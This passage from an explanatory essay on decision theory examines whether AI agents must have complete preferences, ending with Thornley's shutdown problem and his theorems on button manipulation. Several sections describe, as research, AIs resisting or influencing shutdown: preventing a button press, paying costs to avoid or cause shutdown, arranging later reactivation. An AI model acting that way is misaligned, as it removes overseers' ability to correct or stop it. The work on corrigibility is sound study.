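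Bushnaq could avoid this result by letting the preferences be about whole histories, where a history is a complete record of what an agent observes and does. Rohin Shah's 2018 objection to coherence arguments relied on a construction that does this. For any way of behaving, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent behaves that way throughout and 0 to every other history. An agent that behaves that way is certain to get 1, so it maximizes expected utility. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, and so does an owner who tosses coins, if every history the tosses could produce gets a 1.

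This construction creates a problem for both sides. Bushnaq can use it to call any agent a maximizer, but then we can't infer anything about an agent's behavior from the label. Even a system that shuts down whenever someone asks maximizes a utility function over histories. The first premise of the coherence argument also becomes trivially true, because every agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley can't say that the owner's behavior rules out a utility function unless he adds that the function must be about things like eggs, albums and dollars.

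Thornley's position seems to require a much smaller concession. People who use the coherence argument to predict that an AI will gather resources already assume it cares about something more specific than carrying out one exact history.

### A new preference with every choice

Wentworth made the first version of his objection in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, after Thornley had proposed the Caprice Rule. He argued that each time the agent chooses between two options it has no preference between, it adds a preference to its list, along with any others that this one implies. On this view, the agent sees no benefit in signing a contract to complete its preferences now because it expects to complete them anyway. It is "lazy" in the programmer's sense of putting off a computation until the result is needed.

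Thornley agreed that an agent that has chosen A over B must then act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse B. But the agent may still choose either option when offered A and B, A and a slightly better B, or B and a slightly better A. He also accepted that after a wide enough variety of choices, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though this could take a very long time or never happen.

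He also conceded that the agent's indifference to completing its preferences remains a problem. Replacing a gap with a strict preference never leads the agent to do anything it now dislikes, so its present preferences give it no reason to resist the change.

The Caprice Rule adds less to the owner's preferences than Wentworth suggested. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album and later swaps back for free. If they are then offered a choice between the egg plus a dollar and the album, the rule still allows them to take the album, because neither option is better on all of their utility functions. If each swap had added a preference, they would count the egg and the album as equally good and would have to take the egg plus a dollar. Once they pass up the egg plus a dollar, they can't later settle for the egg alone. So the rule sets a minimum for each kind of thing, equal to the best version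 the owner has passed up. These minimums can rise, but they don't create a ranking of eggs against albums.

### The mule between hay and water

An agent that plans ahead may seem to complete its preferences even sooner. In a section of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, Petersen considers an agent that has made enough choices in its decision tree that only one way of filling in its missing preferences fits them. From then on, an observer can predict its behavior from those filled-in preferences.

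Petersen and Chen reply that what an agent does differs from what its preferences permit or require. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can tell that it will reach the hay. But its preferences permitted either choice, and they still don't rank hay above water.

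They also argue that the mule won't start its next decision with completed preferences. If it knew that the later decision might come up, the plan it freely picked at the start already covered what to do then, including any restriction on its later choices. Petersen describes this as a conceptual argument rather than a formal result.

In the comments, Petersen gave an example with letters, which also works for the mule. Suppose it first picks between a small bale and a large bucket, then between a large bale and a small bucket, and gets to keep both things it picked. It can end up with:

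1. the small bale and the large bale
2. the small bale and the small bucket
3. the large bucket and the large bale
4. the large bucket and the small bucket

The third result is better than the second because the mule gets a larger bale and a larger bucket. It has no preference between any other two results, so it can end up with any of them except the second. If it picks the small bale first, it has to pick the large bale next, even though it has no preference between a large bale and a small bucket. An onlooker who repeatedly saw only that second choice would think the mule preferred the large bale.

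Treating the mule as indifferent doesn't work either. If it were indifferent between the small bale and the large bucket, it would have to prefer the small bale to the small bucket. It would then like the large bale even more, and would never end up with two buckets. Petersen concluded that one can always find a complete ranking that explains what an agent has done, but that the real test is predicting what it will do.

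A critic replied that this helps people predict agents but not design them, because if some complete ranking could have produced the behavior, a designer could build an agent with that ranking. This is true of any single result. But if the mule gets different results on different days, no fixed values for bales and buckets can account for all three acceptable results. A designer could still use a utility function over pairs, giving those three the same value and the second a lower one. So whether we need incomplete preferences to explain the mule's behavior again depends on what we take the preferences to be about.

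### Options the agent hadn't thought of

A plan can't cover a choice that the agent never considered. Petersen separates this problem, *unawareness*, from ordinary uncertainty, in which the agent gives every possibility some probability. An unaware agent reaches what it thought was the end of the decision tree and finds another choice there.

Proposition 7 covers the case where the new choices don't lead to any new outcomes. The agent was already heading for an outcome that was acceptable in the original tree, and it remains acceptable because it is still available and nothing better has been added. The agent can therefore choose among the acceptable outcomes as freely as before, so no trammelling occurs.

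When new outcomes do appear, some trammelling can occur. Suppose the owner chooses the album over the egg and expects no more offers. The dealer unexpectedly offers the egg back for a dollar, as in the single-souring pump. To avoid a loss, the owner has to keep the album. Petersen extends DSM to require this by forbidding the agent to pick something if it knew that it could have had something better before.

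The remaining results limit how far this can go. They assume transitive preferences and no chance events.

- *Proposition 8.* The agent's choice stays arbitrary if it can't compare any of the available options with each other, and no other option is better than any of them.
- *Proposition 9.* Suppose the options divide into *comparability classes*, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two options from different classes. Then there are always at least as many options among which its choice stays arbitrary as there are classes.

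The proof of Proposition 9 uses the best option in each class. The agent never has to reject this option, because nothing in the class is better and the agent can't compare it with anything outside the class. From this, Petersen derives a further limit on trammelling as a corollary, which the post also calls Proposition 10.

One class contains A, the egg, and A+, the egg plus a dollar. The other contains B, the album, and B+, the album plus a dollar. The table shows which options the owner may choose when offered two of these, first with no earlier options and then after knowingly having had the chance to take each of the four.

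| Offer | With no history | After all four have been available |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or B+ | Either | Either |
| A+ or B | Either | A+ |
| A or B+ | Either | B+ |
| A or B | Either | Either, since both are worse than something they could have had |

The choice between A+ and B+ stays arbitrary, as Proposition 9 guarantees. But the last column also fits a utility function that assigns 1 to A+ and B+ and 0 to A and B. At first, the owner might have taken the plain egg over the album plus a dollar, which only someone with a gap would do. Now they always take the album plus a dollar, as someone indifferent between the egg and the album would. So Steiner describes this owner correctly. Petersen's propositions show that the agent keeps some freedom to choose, but an agent with complete preferences has that freedom too when it is indifferent.

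The apparent indifference disappears when better options appear. Suppose someone offers the owner a choice between the egg plus one dollar and the album plus two. An indifferent owner would always take the album and two dollars. This owner may take either, because they have never known of a better egg or a better album. An observer who relied on the utility function from the table would wrongly predict that the owner always takes the album. As long as better options keep appearing, no fixed utility function over these outcomes will keep fitting the owner's choices.

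Proposition 9 also excludes many ordinary gaps. The owner of the egg would probably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. The egg plus a million is then comparable with both the egg and the album, which aren't comparable with each other, so the options don't divide into classes. If the egg plus a million is available, the owner has to take it. Thornley had told a commenter that gaps can be limited in size like this but don't have to be. A designer who wants an agent to keep its freedom permanently would need gaps that no improvement can close.

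### After the agent has picked a plan

A couple of months after Petersen published the post, Wentworth commented that it used the wrong notion of trammelling. As he understood DSM, the agent picks one of its acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He didn't think it mattered that nobody knows beforehand which plan the agent will pick. If an agent's preferences gradually became complete, people would call that trammelling even if they couldn't predict which complete preferences it would end up with. On his reading, trammelling still happens under DSM, but all of it happens at the first step.

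Wentworth was thinking of an AI with a shutdown button. Its designers might leave a gap in its preferences between outcomes in which someone presses the button and outcomes in which nobody does. If the AI happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, it may then stop people from pressing it, even though its preferences also permitted a different plan.

The mule example shows why DSM doesn't rule this out. Suppose the way to the hay passes through a gate that the mule knows may be closed. If it is, the mule can take a long detour to the hay or turn back to the water. The mule would rather get hay without a detour, but it has no preference between hay with a detour and water. DSM therefore permits both a plan to take the detour and a plan to turn back. A mule that takes the detour makes an effort to get hay instead of water, although it doesn't prefer hay.

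Petersen agreed that it isn't enough for several plans to be permissible at the start, and said that Thornley's shutdown proposal adds further requirements for this reason. But Petersen thinks permissibility still matters because it shows what the agent doesn't mind. If A, B and C are all permissible, the agent is content with any of them, or with any gamble among them. If only A were permissible, it would object to anything that made B or C more likely. This is a good reason to want preference gaps, but an agent that doesn't mind an outcome may still give something up to avoid it, as the mule's detour shows.

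Wentworth then restated his question in terms of *revealed preferences*, those that an agent's choices display. He wanted an AI that never spends resources to cause or prevent the button press, but does spend them to get better outcomes within each case. An ordinary expected utility maximizer can't behave this way, and he asked whether a capable agent that follows DSM could. He called this his main crux.

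Petersen was wary of inferring preferences from choices. A preferential gap is hard to tell from indifference, and when outcomes are uncertain, the choice also depends on the agent's beliefs, so an observer has "one equation in two unknowns". Petersen hadn't yet worked out how an agent following both DSM and Thornley's other requirements would behave, but thought the limits on trammelling were grounds for optimism.

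Another commenter described an AI that arranges to be switched on again later in better circumstances, then lets people shut it down. If the AI refuses the plan because it crosses the gap, it passes up a sure gain. If it goes ahead, the commenter argued, it acts like a committee of subagents that has struck a deal. Petersen asked for a worked decision tree, and the commenter answered with the single-sweetening pump, in which an agent that follows DSM always makes the first swap. Petersen didn't count this as trammelling, but the commenter thought it worrying regardless, because such an AI will sometimes act to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button.

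### What an observer could check

Much of this exchange is about what "trammelling" means. Petersen uses the word for a shrinking set of permissible options, and Wentworth uses it for what the agent does once it has picked one. They could agree about every move an agent makes and still disagree about whether trammelling has occurred. The black-box objection is also partly about wording, because Bushnaq and Thornley can describe the same choices with a utility function over histories or with incomplete preferences over eggs and albums.

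Other parts of the dispute are about behavior. DSM doesn't determine what the mule does at the closed gate. If the mule follows a single utility function to the end of the tree to save computation, it will take the detour whenever that function favors hay strongly enough. If it tosses a coin at the gate, it will take the detour half the time. If it never works to exchange one kind of outcome for another, it will always turn back to the water. All three mules avoid dominated strategies, but an observer could distinguish them by closing the gate enough times.

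One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* doubted that such differences matter much. The commenter argued that an agent with even infinitely many preference gaps lacks only a simple function for breaking ties, and that the choice of function is unlikely to change the agent's behavior in important ways. That may be true when the options are hay and water, but if an AI has a gap between shutting down today and shutting down next year, how it breaks the tie could determine whether anyone can stop it.

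Testing for a gap is harder than the example with copies of the owner suggests. Adding a dollar to one option is a version of the small improvement argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly what one must assume about a chooser's rationality for such arguments to reveal incompleteness. For example, someone who is indifferent between the egg and the album, but doesn't notice a single dollar when comparing them, could make the same choices as someone with a gap. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) consider observers who can't decide which sets of options the chooser will face. Once the observers stop assuming Completeness, checking whether the choices fit some set of preferences becomes computationally hard.

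The dissertation *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* proposes a test that lets people postpone a choice. Someone counts as indecisive between two options if and only if they would strictly prefer postponing the choice to taking either option now. An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting. This test suits someone who expects to learn what they want, but it could miss an AI with permanent gaps in its preferences, since such an AI has no reason to wait either. People who test an AI have one advantage over economists, because they can restart it from the same state as often as they like and choose every offer it gets.

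## What did philosophy journals conclude about the argument?

Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) concluded that the coherence argument fails, but it located the main fault in a different axiom and gave nearly as much attention to repairing the argument as to criticizing it. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper online in August 2023, less than six months after Thornley's post, and in an issue in 2025. It was the first paper from a special issue on AI safety co-edited by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Meanwhile, philosophers who weren't writing about AI were debating how someone with preferential gaps should gamble, which any decision rule for agents with gaps, including Petersen's, must specify.

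### Bales's three premises

Bales divides the argument into three premises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least roughly comparable to people across a wide range of intellectual work.

- *Exploitability.* For each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- *Avoidance.* AGI won't be exploitable in this way.
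- *Informativeness.* Knowing that AGI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three premises. The first two, together with a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, imply that AGI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. He added the third because a model of AGI is of little use if it doesn't help predict behavior.

### A penny to avoid a tiny risk

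He objects to Exploitability on the grounds that nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. The closest thing to one applies to an agent that puts a patient's life before any amount of money. In outcome A, the patient lives and the agent has a dollar. In B, the patient lives and the agent has nothing. In C, the patient dies. A− is A minus a penny.

1. The agent prefers A− to B, because the patient lives either way and 99 cents is better than nothing.
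2. It prefers B to any gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, however close p is to 1. This is the violation of Continuity.
3. By Transitivity, it prefers A− to every such gamble.

So if the agent holds the gamble, it will pay a penny to guarantee that the patient lives, whether the risk of death is 10% or one in a trillion. But an expected utility maximizer that valued the patient's life a million times as much as a penny would stop paying once the risk fell below about one in a million.

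Bales calls this quasi-exploitation because the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. It gives up a penny for a slightly better chance of what it cares about most. The general version of the argument, which Gustafsson discusses at greater length in *Money-Pump Arguments*, also assumes that whenever an agent prefers A to B, it still prefers some slightly worse version of A to B.

Bales doubts one possible reply, that AGI will avoid quasi-exploitation too. An AGI designed to promote well-being might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of that outcome. This needn't make it easy to swindle. If someone promised it something of infinite value for £100, it would have to consider that the person might be lying and that it might have a better way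 to pursue infinite value with the £100.

Someone could also drop Continuity from the argument. Mathematicians have modeled agents that violate it since the 1950s, and more recent models also drop Completeness. Bales worries that we may not learn much about what AGI will do from models with so few axioms. He takes more seriously the option of keeping Continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that AGI must satisfy it to avoid losses.

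### Continuity or Completeness

Bales accepts that there are exploitability arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but Thornley denied that the argument for Completeness works as a prediction about AI. In a footnote, Bales responds that he suspects this argument succeeds for his purposes, because he wants to model how AGI behaves, while Thornley was asking whether AGI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. He adds that he can't address the issue fully there.

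This difference in purpose doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Thornley's post was also about whether advanced AI will be *representable* as maximizing expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. If the egg's owner gives it up and then always refuses to pay a dollar to get it back, a behavioral model has to allow for that pattern of behavior. So the paper doesn't answer Thornley's objection to Gustafsson's pump.

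The practical consequences depend on which axiom an AGI violates. One that violates only Continuity can still be as single-minded as any expected utility maximizer, while one that violates Completeness may have no preference between some of the outcomes that people worry about.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up both axioms. (Utilities are non-Archimedean if some are infinitely larger than others, as with the patient's life and the penny.) Its case against Completeness begins with how developers collect the human judgments they use to align AI systems. Developers generally make people say which of two alternatives they prefer, and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person who has to rank incomparable things can then appear to be making mistakes.

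### Whether immunity is worth the cost

The case for Avoidance is that developers will work hard to make AGI capable, less capable systems will lose out, and AI itself will help improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these pressures should make AGI less exploitable. Bales accepts that there is some pressure of this kind but doubts that it will make AGI fully immune to exploitation.

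He first points to successful institutions that are exploitable. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z > X > Y, Bob ranks them X > Y > Z, and Carol ranks them Y > Z > X. Then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Democracies can have the same problem when one government replaces another. These examples show that an exploitable organization can do well, but they are weaker evidence about a single AI system, because boards and voters need a procedure that people with different aims will accept and may tolerate some incoherence to get one.

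Bales also mentions that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can notice more differences between situations and form preferences about them, so it has more opportunities to be inconsistent.

His main argument weighs the benefits of immunity against its drawbacks. Immunity helps an agent only if someone would otherwise exploit it, and that person would usually need to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to trade. In practice, people take advantage of each other through threats, lies, economic power and better information. An AGI that satisfied all four axioms would still be vulnerable to all of these.

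Bales identifies three drawbacks to making an AI satisfy the axioms. Developers could put the same effort into something else, such as improving the system's financial reasoning. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation, and maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world is intractable. An agent can instead use a coarser description, which misses some of the world's complexity, or approximate the best choice, which gets only part of the benefit.

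The third disadvantage arises when an AGI designs its own successor. Suppose the AGI has circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to change one of these, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then give up resources to get A instead of C, even though the original AGI prefers C.

This cost doesn't carry over to preferential gaps. If the owner of the egg designed a successor that ranked the album higher, the successor might pay a dollar to swap the egg for the album. But the owner has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so has no reason to object. This fits Thornley's concession that an agent's present preferences give it no reason to resist having its gaps closed. So Bales's third cost is a weaker defense of the gaps Thornley wanted to keep than of circular preferences,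 which few people expect in a capable AI.

In place of Avoidance, Bales proposes that optimization will push AGI toward behaving like an agent that can't be exploited, especially in situations that it often faces or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Grace's idea of a force toward coherence. One reader of *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the forum post that announced the paper, suggested as another fallback that people may have to model AGI the way a poor chess player models a stronger opponent. The player may have no better model than to expect high-scoring moves, even if the opponent's actual thinking is complicated and flawed.

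### Maximizers that don't want the whole world

Bales rejects Informativeness for much the same reason Shah gave in 2018: any behavior fits some utility function. The premise holds only if we restrict the utility functions and probabilities that an AGI might have. For example, suppose its utility function gives 1 for each chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, such an AGI would probably try to gain resources and to survive.

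Bales suggests two sources for such restrictions. If AGI descends from current techniques, researchers can study the systems those techniques produce. There may also be general reasons to expect simple utility functions, for example that they take less computation. Either way, the prediction depends on knowledge of AI that the coherence argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Bales wonders whether the formal model will add much once we know what goals AGI is likely to have.

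A May 2026 LessWrong post took this point further, accepting for the sake of argument that useful AI will maximize some utility function and describing maximizers that wouldn't try to take over everything. Some of them have preferences about their own actions. Suppose a trading system always does whatever makes the most profit. One can define a second system that gets a utility of 1 for copying the first when the first would act legally, 1 for making no trade when the first would break the law, and 0 otherwise. The second system maximizes utility just as strictly as the first, but it trades only within the law.

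Other maximizers have preferences about only a small part of the world. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human and never tries to hack its way out of the game. Both kinds of system can have complete preferences, so these examples don't depend on Thornley being right.

They show that such systems are possible, but not that developers will build them. The post acknowledges that it's easier to give a system feedback about results than about actions. A trading firm learns its profit every day, but may wait years to find out whether a court considers a trade illegal. The post suggests training an unrestricted system first, then training a second one to imitate its acceptable actions, which might roughly double the cost. That wouldn't help if the first system were already capable enough to do serious harm. A series of legal trades can also be part of a plan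 to gain power, so the restriction has to cover whatever people are worried about. The post concludes that people should argue directly about which systems are easier to train, more competitive, and likely to emerge once AI does AI research.

Bales similarly recommends using several models of AGI together, including expected utility theory, informal ideas about goals, game theory for how AGI interacts with people and institutions, and perhaps cognitive scientists' models of the human mind. He expects all of them to be simplifications and some to be misleading.

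### Two boxes and a coin

Bales, in this paper, and Thornley, in the 2023 post, say little about how an agent with preferential gaps should gamble. Philosophers usually discuss this with a puzzle that Caspar Hare introduced in 2010. A dealer tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Someone with the egg owner's preferences can take one box but doesn't know how the coin landed.

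| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg | Album |
| Right box | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

The right box seems better because it offers the same chances of an egg or an album, plus a dollar. But if the coin fell heads, the owner doesn't prefer the album and a dollar to the egg, and if it fell tails, they don't prefer the egg and a dollar to the album. So they know they don't prefer the contents of the right box to those of the left. The puzzle is called opaque sweetening because the owner can't see which prize the dollar sweetens.

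Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for taking the right box. They appeal to Stochastic Dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. For example, suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but anyone who likes money should choose the first.

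The opposing principle, Statewise Maximality, permits you not to prefer a gamble if you're certain that you won't prefer its outcome. Bales himself had defended a similar principle in a 2014 paper with Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield on decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences. One argument for the principle is that you can defer to your better-informed self, who will look in both boxes and not prefer the contents of the right-hand box. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference isn't always sensible. Suppose both boxes contain an egg, and a coin flip determines which box also gets a dollar. You know that you won't be indifferent between the boxes once you look inside, but you should be indifferent now.

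A second argument is that taking the right box can't get the owner anything they prefer to what they would otherwise have had. One way to make this precise is to ignore any result of the coin toss for which the owner has no preference between the outcomes, and to go by the remaining results. But this leads to circular preferences. Consider three gambles on the roll of a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
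|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Egg and $1 | Album | Egg |
| Gamble 2 | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album |
| Gamble 3 | Album | Egg | Egg and $1 |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 on a die roll of 1 or 2, and the owner has no preference between their outcomes on any other roll. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 on a roll of 3 or 4, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 on a roll of 5 or 6.

Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking instead at the separate reasons for wanting each outcome. The owner might want the egg for its beauty and the album for its memories. Each box has an even chance of containing either, so these reasons balance out, and the dollar is a reason to choose the right-hand box.

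They also give a more formal argument, which uses Transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle. The latter lets you ignore any circumstances in which two gambles have the same outcome. The argument also assumes that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, it doesn't matter which of two equally likely events brings which outcome. For instance, the owner shouldn't care whether they get the egg on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse. Now consider four gambles:

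| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| Gamble B | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| Gamble C | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| Gamble D | Album | Egg | Nothing |

1. Each gamble differs from the one above it only by exchanging "nothing" with the egg or the album. The owner should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by Transitivity between A and D.
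2. A and D both give nothing on 5 or 6, so the owner can ignore those rolls. What remains is an even chance of the egg or the album, assigned to the rolls in opposite ways. So the owner shouldn't care which way round a coin assigns the egg and the album.
3. The owner should therefore be indifferent between the left box and an imaginary box that holds the album on heads and the egg on tails.
4. The right box is a dollar better than the imaginary box however the coin fell, so the owner should prefer the right box to the left one.

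One could resist this by claiming that it matters whether heads or tails brings the egg when the other side brings nothing. Francis and Gustafsson think this would mean giving up nearly all reasoning based on probabilities. Their conclusion is conditional because they aren't convinced that rationality permits preferential gaps, and Gustafsson has written a further money-pump argument for Completeness.

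The even-odds version of John and David's pizza example has the same structure. Whichever pizza the committee starts with, it doesn't prefer the result of swapping, so Statewise Maximality permits it to refuse both swaps. Stochastic Dominance requires it to prefer accepting both, because doing so leaves the chance of anchovy at one half and replaces a one-half chance of mushroom with the same chance of pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the committee loses something by keeping its vetoes therefore depends on Stochastic Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend.

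### Marbles and matchsticks

Agreeing to take the right box doesn't settle how an agent with gaps should choose in general. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has a preferential gap between keeping what she has and gaining four of one kind while losing two of the other. (Caring about two kinds of things doesn't have to produce gaps. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, incommensurability is a relation among options, not objectives, and it arises only if the agent's preferences are incomplete.)

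Someone offers Mira a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average, she gains one of each. She neither likes nor dislikes risk, and each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as the last. This suggests she should prefer the coin toss to what she has, since she would certainly accept a free marble and a free matchstick.

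But she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she has. Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you also prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. So Mira shouldn't prefer the game. Otherwise, she would have no preference between either trade and keeping what she has, but would prefer a coin toss between the two trades to keeping what she has. This would be strange, because she doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake.

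Lederman at first thought it obvious that Negative Dominance should win, but he came to see a real puzzle. The case for playing needs only Independence and the assumption that Mira values a gamble at its average when only one kind of thing is at stake. Each pair below gives the change in her matchsticks, then the change in her marbles.

1. She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
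2. Improve two of the results by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved die to what she has.
3. Two sides of the improved die now give (−4, 4) and (0, 4). The marbles are the same, so she values an even chance of these at their average, (−2, 4). The other two sides give (4, 0) and (4, −4), which she values at (4, −2).
4. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved die and an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the game. So she prefers the game to what she has.

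Lederman (2023) proves several versions of this result in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The conflict remains even if extra marbles are worth less and less to Mira, or if she dislikes risk when only marbles are at stake. He also proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance if one gives up Independence. So someone can take the right box and still turn down Mira's game. Taking the right box doesn't violate Negative Dominance, because one of the prizes it might hold, the egg and a dollar, is better than the plain egg that the left box might hold.

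Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, using a job offer as a counterexample. One package has a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone could sensibly prefer the first package to the coin toss, because its salary and vacation are both above the toss's average, without preferring it to either package the toss could give.

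Critics of Negative Dominance accuse its supporters of an "overall-ranking fetish", which means caring about how outcomes rank overall beyond the reasons for wanting them. Lederman thinks these critics have a fetish of their own, since their view requires Mira to value a feature of the whole game that isn't reflected in her preferences about its prizes. He isn't satisfied with giving up Independence either, because the usual reason for doing so is that people may reasonably dislike risk, and Mira doesn't dislike risk.

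Complete preferences avoid the conflict, so Lederman accepts that the puzzle is some evidence for Completeness, but he doesn't think it is strong evidence. Difficulty comparing gambles may reveal little about how their prizes compare, just as disagreement about the value of a bet doesn't make it unclear which of two piles of dollar bills is worth more. And if Mira knows that neither trade is better than, worse than, or exactly as good for her as what she has, it's hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference.

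### How an agent with gaps would gamble

When *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies Petersen's rule to chance events, the rule compares plans by their averages on each of the agent's desirability measures, so it is consistent with Independence.

Suppose the owner again has two utility functions. Both give the egg 5 and a dollar 1, but the first gives the album 10 and the second gives it 2. The left box averages 7.5 on the first function and 3.5 on the second. The right box averages 8.5 and 4.5, so the owner has to take it.

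Mira might have one utility function that counts a matchstick as 3 and a marble as 1, and another that swaps the two numbers. Each trade scores 10 on one function and −2 on the other, so she has a gap between making the trade and keeping what she has. The coin toss between the trades averages 4 on both functions, so she has to play. The Caprice Rule gives the same answers if the agent compares expected utilities.

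| What the agent accepts | The two boxes | Mira's game |
|---|---|---|
| Statewise Maximality | It may take either box | It may refuse to play |
| Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance | It takes the right box | It may refuse to play |
| Averages on each utility function | It takes the right box | It plays |

The answer about Mira's game comes from how Petersen values gambles, not from DSM's condition about the past. A designer could combine that condition with a different way of valuing gambles, but Petersen's results about chance events rely on the averages, so they wouldn't automatically apply to the new agent.

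The choice matters if the designer wants an agent that doesn't work to exchange one kind of outcome for another, as in Thornley's journal paper on shutdown. An agent that goes by averages may never give up anything to exchange marbles for matchsticks or the reverse, but it will give something up for a coin toss that makes one exchange or the other. Mira, for instance, would give up half a marble's worth of value to play. If she satisfied Negative Dominance, she wouldn't prefer to do so, because each possible result would be worse than an exchange she already doesn't prefer to what she has.

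## Can incomplete preferences keep an AI from resisting shutdown?

In 2023, the year of his post on coherence theorems, Thornley gave the dispute practical importance by entering an AI Alignment Awards contest on the *shutdown problem*. The problem is to create an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley suggested giving the agent preferential gaps between shutting down at one time and at another.

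In their 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for an agent that wouldn't resist shutdown, but didn't find one. Thornley, posting on LessWrong as EJT, attributed this to the coherence arguments. He wrote that the group had considered only agents with complete preferences because those arguments seemed to show that Completeness was unavoidable. If they don't show this, designers can try agents with incomplete preferences.

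### Three theorems about the button

Two of Thornley's 2024 works share the main title *The shutdown problem*. The version published in *Philosophical Studies* proves three theorems about why the problem is hard, and the other contains his solution.

The First Theorem concerns a moment when the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause a press. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

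- *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would do next and uses this to evaluate its present actions.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If the agent is indifferent between two results, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
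- *Transitivity.*
- *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

An agent that meets these six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the result it expects without a press to the result it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause a press. The proof shows that the agent treats its three actions as different odds of the same two results, and Better Chances then requires it to choose the odds it likes best. The conditions don't include completeness, so an agent with a gap between the two results can satisfy all six and have no preference among the three actions. An agent with no preference might still tamper with the button, so this isn't yet enough to make it safe.

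The Second Theorem shows why an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it is shut down. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent, so any improvement or worsening of either one creates a preference. Thornley imagines an AI that might discover zero to five facts in either a short history or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short and a long history. If the AI always prefers more facts to fewer when the lengths are equal, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers an earlier shutdown or a later one, and by the First Theorem it will try to bring about the one it prefers.

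The Third Theorem makes it less likely that the time and energy needed for tampering would deter the agent. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and *Pareto Indifference*. The last of these means that the agent cares only about when the button is pressed and how well it achieves its goals at each step. The theorem also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient. Let L be a long history, and let S be the same history cut short by the button.

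1. Because the agent is patient, it prefers some L⁺, with less now and more later, to L. It also prefers L to some L⁻, with more now and less later.
2. By Completeness, it weakly prefers L to S or S to L.
3. If it weakly prefers L to S, it prefers L⁺ to S. It will give something up now to avoid the press.
4. If it weakly prefers S to L, it prefers S to L⁻. It will give something up now to get the press.

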